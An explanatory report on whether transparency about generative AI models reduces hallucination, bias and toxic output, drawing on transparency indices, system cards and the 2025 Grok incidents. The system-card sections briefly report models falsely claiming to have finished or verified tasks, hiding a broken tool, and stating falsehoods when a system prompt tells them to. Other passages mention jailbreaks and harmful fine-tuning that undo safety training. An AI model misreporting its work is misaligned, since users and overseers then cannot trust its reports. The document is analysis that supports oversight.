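# Transparency of generative AI models as a means of reducing hallucination, bias and toxic output

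## What transparency means and why it is expected to help

Generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce new text, images or other material in response to a request. Their output can be false or abusive, and it can treat people differently because of their race or gender. Transparency covers several ways of opening the models to people who did not build them. Developers can publish information about a model or let outsiders use or examine it, and researchers can work out what its internal numbers represent.

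Many researchers expect transparency to reduce hallucination, bias and toxic output. The idea appeals to them partly because of open-source software, where anyone may read the code and, in theory, enough independent reviewers will find every bug. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, doubt that the comparison holds for language models. Whether it does depends largely on how developers make a model and where in that process a fault can enter.

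### How a generative model works

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a language model into six stages: data preparation, model preparation, training, alignment, inference (running the finished model) and evaluation. Developers begin by gathering an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, which they clean, strip of duplicates and mix in chosen proportions. In pretraining, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly adjusts the model so that it better predicts each token from the ones before it. These adjustments change the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The largest models have trillions of weights, and nobody can simply look up the one that holds a given fact or prejudice. Image generators work differently in detail, but they also get their weights from a huge collection, mostly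 of captioned pictures.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on sample answers and then on people's judgements of its answers, so that it becomes more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn that this later training can pass the raters' biases on to the model and does not guarantee that its answers are true.

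When a user sends a message, the model turns it into numbers and transforms them layer by layer. These intermediate values are the activations. The weights stay the same from one message to the next, while the activations depend on the input. The calculation ends in a set of token probabilities, one for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

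P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Anyone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words can compare two passages that the model did not produce. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with either leaves or water. If the model has learned something about the physical world from its training, it should give "leaves" the higher probability, even if neither word is the most likely continuation. A researcher who sees only the text a model generates cannot run this test.

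Commercial products add more software around the model. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, goes before the user's message. Most companies keep it hidden, according to Michaelov and colleagues. The product may also include filters, web search and a store of the user's past conversations. An offensive answer can result from the pretraining data, later training, the system prompt or a filter that failed to block it, and the user can't tell which from the answer alone.

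### Four kinds of harmful output

Hallucination is fluent output that is false, or that its supposed source does not support. An output can have one of these faults without the other. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, an error that can be caught with an encyclopedia. If a model summarises a medical record and adds that the patient smokes, which the record doesn't mention, the summary is unfaithful to its source even if the patient does smoke. A faithful summary of a mistaken record is fully supported by its source but partly false. A checker therefore needs reliable facts about the world to find false claims, and the source document to find unsupported ones.

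*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) follows an earlier taxonomy in distinguishing intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts source material, from extrinsic hallucination, which invents facts that no source in the training data contains. According to that taxonomy, thin coverage of some countries in the training data is a main cause of invented facts about them. This causal claim is very hard to test on a model whose training data is secret.

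Demographic bias is output that differs by race, gender or a similar trait when that trait should not matter. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites an early case in which numerical representations of words, derived from news articles, completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

Cultural bias is output that treats one culture's names, customs or values as the default. For example, a model asked for a wedding story, with no country mentioned, might describe a white dress and a church every time. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) explains how web data could tilt a model this way. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Although the web is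 very large, a narrow group of people wrote or selected much of what ends up in a training set.

Toxic output is hateful, abusive or demeaning text or images, such as a slur in the continuation of a harmless sentence. Bender and colleagues report an experiment in which models produced text with high toxicity scores after non-toxic prompts. The same researchers examined GPT-2's training data and found 63,000 documents from forums that Reddit had banned and 272,000 from unreliable news sites. This finding makes the training data a plausible cause of toxic output, though it does not establish that any of those documents led to any particular sentence.

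### Disclosure, access and interpretability

Disclosure means that a developer publishes information about a model, its data, its tests or its use. Developers usually do this in a system card, where they describe the model and report its tests at release. Outside researchers now score companies on how much they disclose.

Access means that outsiders can use or examine the system itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs, typically through an API, the interface to a model on the developer's servers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations and train the model further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to materials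 such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results, though sharing documentation is really a matter of disclosure. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets white-box access, usually without the training data. A fully open model also comes with its training code and all or most of its training data.

Interpretability is a set of methods for working out what a model's internal numbers represent and how they produce its output. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a claim is false, from the model's activations, or steer the model by changing its activations while it runs.

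A company that publishes a model's weights without describing its data or tests provides access but no disclosure. It doesn't provide interpretability either, because the weights are only a long list of numbers until someone works out what they do. OpenAI did nearly the opposite with GPT-4. It published a list of risks, including hallucination, harmful content and unfair treatment of groups, but kept the training data secret. *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card* describes its own position on the model's biases as "speculative".

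### From datasheets to audits

The argument for transparency took shape in 2018, before today's chatbots, with a proposal for documenting datasets. Gebru and colleagues observed that every electronic component comes with a datasheet, while datasets, which shape a model's behavior, had no standard documentation. They drew up questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and cleaned it, and what people should use it for. Some questions ask whether the dataset identifies groups by age or gender, and in what proportions, and how anyone checked that a sample is representative. The answers would help buyers and users of the data choose well. Creators were to read the questions before collecting anything and write the answers by hand, in the hope that the effort would change what they collected. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that a datasheet does not verify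 what is in the dataset.

Later that year, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) made a matching proposal for finished models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card of one or two pages would report test results separately for each demographic group and for combinations of groups, since an average can hide a failure. They cited a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women and many Black workers, but the women were white secretaries and the Black workers were men in the factories. Reporting a model's results only by gender and by race separately can likewise hide failures that affect Black women. Model cards were partly meant for the people affected by a model, who might use them to seek a remedy. The proposal asked for little about training data, because details "may not be possible to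 provide in practice".

By 2021 training sets had grown so large that Bender and colleagues warned of "documentation debt", in which a developer's data is undocumented and already too large to document. They argued that without documentation, nobody can study the data to reduce the harm it causes. They wanted developers to budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as that budget would cover. Developers have generally not followed this advice. Zingg and colleagues describe the training data of current models as too large to inspect in enough depth, either by hand or with automated tools.

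After ChatGPT, calls for transparency shifted from documentation to access to the models themselves. In *Why open source generative AI models are an ethical way forward*, a comment in *Nature*, Spirling (2023) asked governments to fund large collaborative projects, like the particle physics laboratory CERN, to build open models for research, but thought scientists might need to be cautious about releasing the results to the public. A year later, Casper and colleagues made the fullest technical case for access, criticizing voluntary audits in which a company only lets outsiders query a model.

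Michaelov and colleagues restated the case for transparency on scientific grounds in March 2026, arguing that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or explaining their behaviour. They allow exceptions, such as showing that a behaviour can occur at all. Open weights remove most of the obstacles to evaluation and comparison. They are only sometimes enough to explain behaviour, because a question about the effect of training data may require the data.

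### The argument in four steps

Together, these works support the reasoning that transparency lets outsiders detect a harm, trace its cause, make a change that reduces it, and check that the change worked. Casper and colleagues cover the first three steps when they credit white-box access with better ways to "detect symptoms, understand causes, and mitigate harms", and the fourth when they discuss how auditors can judge a developer's repairs. Each step has its own requirements, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

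Detecting a harm requires at least the ability to send a model many inputs and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, because the evidence then comes from the actual system. One bad answer proves that a harm can happen, but proving that it does not happen is much harder because nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit its users' politics. With outputs alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it seems not to. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a probe to tell whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no probe can, the model probably does not represent the difference, which is stronger evidence than any number of examples. However, a probe may also fail because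 it is poorly designed.

Tests for toxicity and bias can also mislead. Bender and colleagues cite findings that Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring toxicity, gave higher scores to sentences that mention marginalised groups. They add that auditors mostly test for bias using categories from American law, such as race and gender, and may miss groups that matter elsewhere.

Laboratory tests also don't measure how often real users encounter harmful output. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, want companies to publish regular reports that define each kind of harmful output, estimate how often it occurred, and assess how well the countermeasures worked. A small sample of conversations would be enough to estimate the frequency. They accept that such reporting is infeasible for open models that people run on their own machines, because no company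 sees those conversations. Two kinds of transparency conflict here, because the models that outsiders can examine most closely are also the ones whose everyday use is hardest to measure.

Finding the cause of a faulty output requires testing the possible causes separately. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed product because they cannot run the model without its hidden instructions and filters. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. Asking the model for its reasons is little help, since Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions. With access to the weights, researchers can test the model by itself and examine its internal workings. If they also have the training data, they can retrain the model without one part of that data and see whether the behaviour changes.

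Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) set out a notation for such experiments in *Project Greenhouse*. They draw training as a network in which the points are artifacts, such as a body of text or a set of weights, and the arrows are the computations that turn some artifacts into others. Removing one input from an arrow gives a data ablation, the experiment just described. They did most of their training on a handful of GPUs, the chips on which AI models run, but their model only reorders search results. Few outsiders could pay to repeat the training of a large general model even once. A single repetition may not be conclusive anyway, because two training runs on identical data can give different weights. Michaelov and colleagues recommend several runs with different random starting points. A cheaper alternative is to search the training data for suspicious material, but finding it there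 doesn't prove that it affected the model.

To reduce the harm, someone has to change the data, the weights, the system prompt or the filters. An outsider who has the weights can change a private copy, but one who doesn't can only report the fault and hope that the company acts. Even a company that wants to fix the fault may have no lasting way to do so. The main repair available from black-box testing is further training on the bad examples, and Casper and colleagues note that this can leave the underlying fault in place. They also cite experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Zingg and colleagues add that the developer of an open-weight model cannot force the people who run it to keep an output filter.

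Some fixes cause new problems. The makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text, discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. Because the list was public, Bender and colleagues could argue that the rule must also have removed some pages by and for gay and transgender people, who use some of those words about themselves.

Checking a repair means running the same test on the model before and after. This requires the old version to remain available and the new one to stay unchanged, and closed products often meet neither condition. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by as much as 60%. The versions of GPT-3.5 from that study are no longer available, so nobody can repeat it in full. A developer who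 knows the test questions can also raise the score by correcting the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. For this reason, Casper and colleagues would give auditors the weights from before and after a repair, and the data the developer used to make it.

### Is seeing a system enough?

The main general objection to transparency predates the chatbots. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people too readily equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and ask whether opening a black box would ever be enough. Their objection applies at two points in the four steps, since someone may see the weights without understanding what caused an answer, or understand the cause but lack the power to remove it.

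Zingg and colleagues give a technical reason for the point about understanding. Programmers write software for other people to read, and a reviewer can trace a line of code to its effect, but cannot do the same with a model's weights. Users also cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published data, because training does not repeat exactly and very few organisations could afford to try. Methods that would let outsiders verify a training run have worked on models with about a billion weights but are not yet efficient enough for the largest ones. So a developer could say it had removed abusive material from the training data and publish the cleaned data, but everyone else would still have to trust that the new model was trained on it.

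How far this applies depends on the harm. Zingg and colleagues are concerned with security, and much of their argument assumes that a developer or intruder has hidden something on purpose. A few poisoned documents among billions are very hard to find. Ordinary bias is easier to find because nobody has disguised it and it tends to run through large parts of the data, so a sample or a word count can reveal it. In both cases, it is still difficult to connect what is in the data with what the model produces.

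Defenders of openness mostly accept that inspection is not sufficient but argue that it is necessary. Michaelov and colleagues write that open models "merely provide the opportunity to interpret results transparently". The claim that inspection is necessary is somewhat too broad, because a company can find and fix a biased model without outside scrutiny, and black-box tests can expose a harm without access to the model's internals. Inspection becomes necessary when outsiders want to know why the harm arose, or want better evidence than the company's assurance that it is gone.

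Openness may also help before anyone inspects a model. Casper and colleagues expect developers who must explain their methods to auditors to take fewer risks from the start. Zingg and colleagues see the same possibility, but also a danger that people will trust a model merely because it is open, even if nobody has really examined it.

None of this provides the power that Ananny and Crawford found missing. Casper and colleagues observe that, without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors see. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if companies will not report on their models' harms, policymakers must require them to do so.

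## What companies publish: the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

AI companies publish a great deal about their models, but each chooses its own subjects and format, so their documents are hard to compare. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used the same 100 yes-or-no questions to score 13 companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The average score was 40.69 out of 100.

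Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started the index in October 2023 and published a second edition in May 2024. In July 2026 the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still presented the December 2025 edition as the latest. (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

### How the index works

Each of the 100 questions, or indicators, is worth one point and comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an answer that would earn the point. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, human labor and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards. The remaining 36 are "downstream" and cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, how the company handles misuse and whether it publishes the system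 prompt.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six others: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They also had an AI agent look for material they had missed, and manually reviewed everything it found. Two people scored every item, and the team gave companies a chance to clarify their practices and disclose more.

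Scores under this procedure depend on effort as well as openness. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team. A low score can therefore mean that a company withholds information, or that it did not make the effort to write it up for outsiders.

### Scores by company and topic

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, and earned six points that no other company did. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs formed the top group, which averaged 78. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, formed a middle group that averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Midjourney and xAI tied for the lowest score, 14.

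The three leaders all sell mainly to businesses. The gap between business-focused companies and the rest is widest for upstream information, where the four business-focused companies averaged about five times as many points as the other nine, by Stanford CRFM's count. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the exact middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

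Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They have legal and commercial reasons to keep training data secret. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, also scored zero on information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

Developers that released their models' weights often published little other information about them. As a group, the five developers of open-weight models outscored the eight developers of closed models in every part of the index, but that lead came from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30.

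### Indicators that bear on harmful output

None of the 100 indicators has hallucination, bias or toxicity in its name. Earlier editions distinguished tests for unintentional harms, such as bias, from tests for malicious uses, such as disinformation. The 2025 edition groups both under risks, along with a model's limitations and trustworthiness, so a reader can't tell from a point for risk evaluation whether the company tested for bias. Several indicators still cover information close to what an outsider would need to find, explain or correct a harmful output.

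| Indicator | What the developer must disclose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties (five indicators) | The training data's size, languages and subject areas, whether a third party has access to it, and enough detail to replicate it | 15% of points on average |
| Risks evaluation | Results of risk tests from before release, published at release | 4 of 13 companies |
| Reproducible risks evaluation | Code and prompts for repeating those tests | IBM only |
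| Mitigations efficacy | The measured effect of safeguards added in later training | 3 of 13 |
| Reproducible mitigations evaluation | Code and prompts for repeating that measurement | None |
| Train-test overlap | How far the training data overlaps with the data used to test the model's capabilities | None |
| Open weights | The weights themselves | 5 of 13 |
| Specialized access | Whether the developer gives anyone special access to the model | 2 of 13 |

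The score for data properties matters most for finding causes. If a model treats American weddings as the default, the share of English text in its training data is an obvious thing to check, but most companies do not publish it. Even complete percentages would only suggest a cause, which outsiders would still have to test by experiment.

Train-test overlap makes a reported accuracy score less trustworthy. Suppose a company tests its model on 1,000 factual questions, 300 of which appeared in the training data with their answers. The model may answer those 300 correctly from memory and still invent answers to new questions as often as before. No company adequately discloses this overlap, so readers cannot correct the published scores for it.

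Companies disclosed even less about whether their safeguards work. Three published evidence of an effect, but none published the code and prompts needed to repeat the measurement. The other ten published at most a description of their safeguards. Five of the developers release open weights, which partly makes up for this because researchers can run their own tests on the finished model. To measure a safeguard's effect, however, researchers also need the version from before it was added.

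### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reversal of the previous year's progress, but the researchers had also changed the test and the set of companies they scored.

Only nine of the 100 indicators are the same as in 2024, while 36 derive from old ones and 55 are new. Many of the new indicators cover how companies acquire their data and how people use their models, two topics on which companies disclose little. Others require more detail than before. For example, two of the old indicators required a developer to define or describe its model's risks, but their replacement requires a list of the specific risks the developer considered when building the model. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points.

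The group of companies changed too. The 2024 edition covered 14, of which nine returned. The four newcomers scored poorly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each. Leaving them out gives a 2025 average of

(13 × 40.69 − 32 − 26 − 14 − 14) / 9 ≈ 49

for the nine that returned. The newcomers thus account for about half of the distance between 58 and 41. The exact comparison would also have to leave out the five companies that dropped out after 2024.

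The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from that year's reports, because each company used its report to publish new information, on 16.6 indicators on average. Mistral and Anthropic submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by only 5, so not submitting a report does not always lower a company's score much.

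Some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it used to train its model and how much carbon this emitted, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, although both submitted reports in both years. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and now rank last and second to last. A harder test would lower every company's score but would not by itself push those two below the others. The change of topics may have hurt them more, however. IBM and Writer improved significantly on the same test.

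The evidence suggests that several large companies disclose less than they used to, but the averages cannot show how much less. It is also unclear how much the decline matters for hallucination or bias. AI21 is the clearest case of a company withdrawing something it had disclosed, and the figures it withdrew are unrelated to either problem.

### Why a high score does not mean a better model

The index measures only what companies disclose, without any testing of the models' output. A company earns the point for risk evaluation by publishing its results, good or bad. If one developer reports that its model favors men's job applications and another reports that its model does not, both get the same credit. IBM's score of 95 is therefore not evidence that its models hallucinate less than OpenAI's.

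Because the indicators are weighted equally, the total is also a poor guide to any single harm. Disclosing the energy, carbon and water used in training earns three points, as many as publishing a risk evaluation, the means to repeat it, and evidence that the safeguards work. A company with a low total can still have disclosed something useful. xAI, for example, tied for last place but has published the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

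To test whether disclosure reduces harm, researchers would need to compare changes in companies' disclosures with independent measurements of their models' errors and biases over several years. Even if models improved as disclosure increased, disclosure might not be the cause, because a company that cares about safety might both disclose more and build better models.

### Hallucination and bias in the GPT-6 Astra system card

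A system card shows more directly what an outsider can learn about a model's faults. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long document mostly about cybersecurity and whether the model stays within its instructions. OpenAI has since released a successor, which the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes.

The Astra card has one short section on hallucination. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model answer instead. It then measured how often the new answer contained any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports "substantially fewer factual errors" than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least before answering. The rates appear in a chart,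 and the text gives only the direction of the change.

Using real conversations is a strength, because people ask ChatGPT things that test writers might not think of. But the sample contains only errors that users noticed and reported, so it probably misses many plausible falsehoods. OpenAI also warns that these cases are unusually difficult and cautions against reading the results as the rate of hallucination in everyday use. The card therefore does not include an estimate of how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use.

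The way OpenAI chose the conversations may also make the new model look better than it is. If some of the flagged errors came from Sol, the test includes questions Sol is already known to get wrong. A new model that was wrong just as often, but about different things, would score better on that sample. OpenAI makes a similar point about its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It expected older models to do badly on these tests because it had designed the prompts to defeat those models. The improvement in factual accuracy may well be real, but a fresh sample of ordinary conversations would provide better evidence.

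Two further tests concern false statements, although OpenAI classifies them as deception. In one, the model does a programming task and testers check whether it falsely reports having finished or verified its work. Sol did this four times as often as Astra when both were reasoning at full effort. In the other, the model needs a web search but the search tool is broken, and Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. Users can't tell from these ratios how common the problem still is, since a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

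The card has much less on bias. None of the headings in its first nine sections, which cover safety, health, hallucination and alignment, mentions bias or fairness. The contents list in OpenAI's PDF of the card goes from jailbreaks to medical questions to hallucination, without a test of whether the model treats people differently by race or gender. OpenAI does report on hateful content. When testers combined text and images in requests that its rules forbid, Astra did slightly worse than Sol on hate, though the difference was not statistically significant. That test measures whether the model goes along with a hateful request, not whether it insults or stereotypes people without being asked.

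### What it would take to repeat the tests

To repeat the hallucination test, an outsider would need the conversations, a record of the error each user flagged, the grading instructions, and the facts the graders relied on. The instructions are necessary because two graders can disagree about whether an imprecise statement counts as an error. OpenAI has good reason not to publish its customers' conversations, even without their names, but it could let an independent auditor use them under supervision.

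Access to the right version of the model is another obstacle. OpenAI says that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those first released. It also advises against comparing scores across system cards, because its "policies, graders, datasets, evaluations, and other measurement details evolve over time". These warnings are sensible, but they mean that readers cannot compare two cards to see whether hallucination fell and have to rely on the comparison OpenAI chose to run.

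The card's medical results show that a company can do better. HealthBench Professional is a public test of how well a model handles the kinds of tasks that clinicians bring to it. Since longer answers tend to earn more points, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra scored 68.2 before the adjustment, with answers averaging 3,185 characters, so its final score is

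68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 64.7

against 60.5 for Sol. Anyone can check this arithmetic, and a researcher who can use the model through the API can run the test too. That possibility is valuable because companies make mistakes. On September 22 OpenAI corrected its HealthBench figures for Astra after finding that it had configured the tests wrongly. A similar mistake in the hallucination test would be much harder for outsiders to discover.

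### How Anthropic reports on the same faults

Other companies test for different things. Two days before Astra's release, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. In one test, the model must answer factual questions from memory but may decline to answer. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

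This result shows why a single figure for hallucination can mislead. For example, one model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, get 10 wrong and decline 30, while its successor gets 70 right and 20 wrong and declines 10. The successor's extra correct answers may come from more knowledge or from good guesses, but it also gives users twice as many false answers. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does, which is greater in medicine than in a quiz. A company that published only the number of correct answers would report an improvement and omit the increase in false ones.

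Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to imagine input it had not received or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. It more often obeyed a system prompt telling it to assert something false, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. In that case the false statement comes partly from the instructions of whoever built the product.

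Unlike the Astra card, Anthropic's includes a section on demographic bias. It uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of questions that test whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks the information to answer. Because the benchmark is public, outsiders can put the same questions to the model themselves, but the questions may also end up in the training data. Anthropic tests separately for political bias. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as slightly more even-handed on politics than Claude Opus 5. Both comparisons are between Anthropic's own models, and the company ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself.

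Neither company gives outsiders much help in tracing a fault to the training data. OpenAI's card describes Astra's data as "diverse datasets" that the company filtered, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and it names its web crawler, but that account does not give the proportions. The next release, in November, did not change this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each new system card at length, wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the training section had "no meaningful differences" from earlier ones.

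### Reporting on harm after release

System cards appear before the public has used a model. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* examines what 13 organizations publish once people are using their models. The nonprofit, which brings together companies and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess progress on four practices: sharing information about usage, supporting research on the models' effects on society, reporting incidents and violations of company policy, and sharing user feedback.

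The leading organizations had made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three. The rest of the field had made only limited progress on reporting incidents. Partnership on AI concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. The providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other kinds of deliberate misuse remains unknown.

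Privacy does not fully explain the lack of figures on harm. Partnership on AI found that companies which run their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. Counting false or biased answers would take more work than sorting conversations by topic, because someone has to judge each answer. But both tasks use the same conversations, and graders would need to check only a sample, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose.

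Companies also prioritize feedback on security risks over broader safety concerns, and some voluntarily report security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users and society. They are therefore more likely to seek reports of ways to steal data through a chatbot than reports that the chatbot invents facts about a user's country.

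## A published system prompt: Grok's offensive posts in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI. It is available as an app and also replies publicly to people who tag its account on the social network X. On X, it spread a racist conspiracy theory in May 2025 and praised Adolf Hitler in July. xAI blamed the instructions given to the model both times. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts between the two incidents.

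The system prompt is the easiest part of a chatbot to inspect and fix. It is written in ordinary language, so outsiders can read it without special tools. The developer can rewrite it within hours and change every later conversation, whereas retraining a model takes much longer.

### The May posts and the decision to publish

The first dispute over Grok's prompt came in February 2025. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, X users discovered that an update to the prompt had briefly blocked Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In a since-deleted post, Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

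In the early hours of May 14, Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Users spotted the fault immediately because the replies were public and plainly irrelevant. Grok also told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence, but xAI soon confirmed that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI reversed the change but did not publish its wording or name the person responsible.

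xAI then put its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and which keeps a dated record of every change. In the statement quoted by IT-Online, it promised that the public could review the prompts and "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok".

### Competing explanations for the July posts

The weekend before Tuesday, July 8, xAI added an instruction to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it had good evidence for them. That Tuesday, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. xAI removed the instruction the same day, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports, and announced a new measure to block hate speech before Grok posts it.

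The programmer Simon Willison, in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, soon guessed that the cause was the "politically incorrect" line in the repository, together with another that told Grok to assume that subjective views in the media were biased. On July 9, Musk instead blamed Grok for being too compliant with users' prompts. This may explain some of the posts, but The Decoder reports that others appeared in threads where nobody had clearly prompted them.

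xAI's own investigation produced a third explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought back a set of "deprecated", or abandoned, instructions. They affected how Grok interpreted posts on X and remained active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8. One of them told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the outdated instructions made Grok mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

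The instruction that xAI blamed had never been in the repository of published prompts. Willison searched the repository's history for it, then added a correction to his earlier guess. He had used the published prompt to identify a plausible cause within days, but it was not the actual cause if xAI is right.

xAI's version has some points in its favor. The published line asked for claims to be "well substantiated", which praise of Hitler is not, and an instruction to echo the tone of extremist posts would explain the behavior more directly. The timing also fits, since the worst posts came on the Tuesday and the published line dated from the weekend. However, only xAI knows when the software changed. The company also removed the published line and took the bot offline on the same day, so Grok's recovery can't show which set of instructions had done the damage.

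### Was the model at fault?

In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". Outsiders had no way to check this, and an instruction's effect depends on how the model was trained. Ian Bicking, whose objection Willison added to his post, thought it credulous to blame a prompt update at all, because a small change to the prompt would not push other models into racism and Nazism. Bicking offered no test of this claim. If he is right, the instructions set off the July posts, but the tendency was already in Grok's weights.

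A fairly simple experiment could have shown which explanation was right. Researchers would give the July version of Grok the same set of X posts under four conditions: with the published line, with the abandoned instructions, with both, and with neither. If only the abandoned instructions produced antisemitic replies, xAI would be right about the trigger. Repeating the experiment on other companies' models would show whether Grok was unusually easy to prompt into such replies. Outsiders had the published line and could have tried it on other models. They could not run the full experiment on Grok because they lacked its weights, the complete set of abandoned instructions, and the software that combined those instructions with users' posts.

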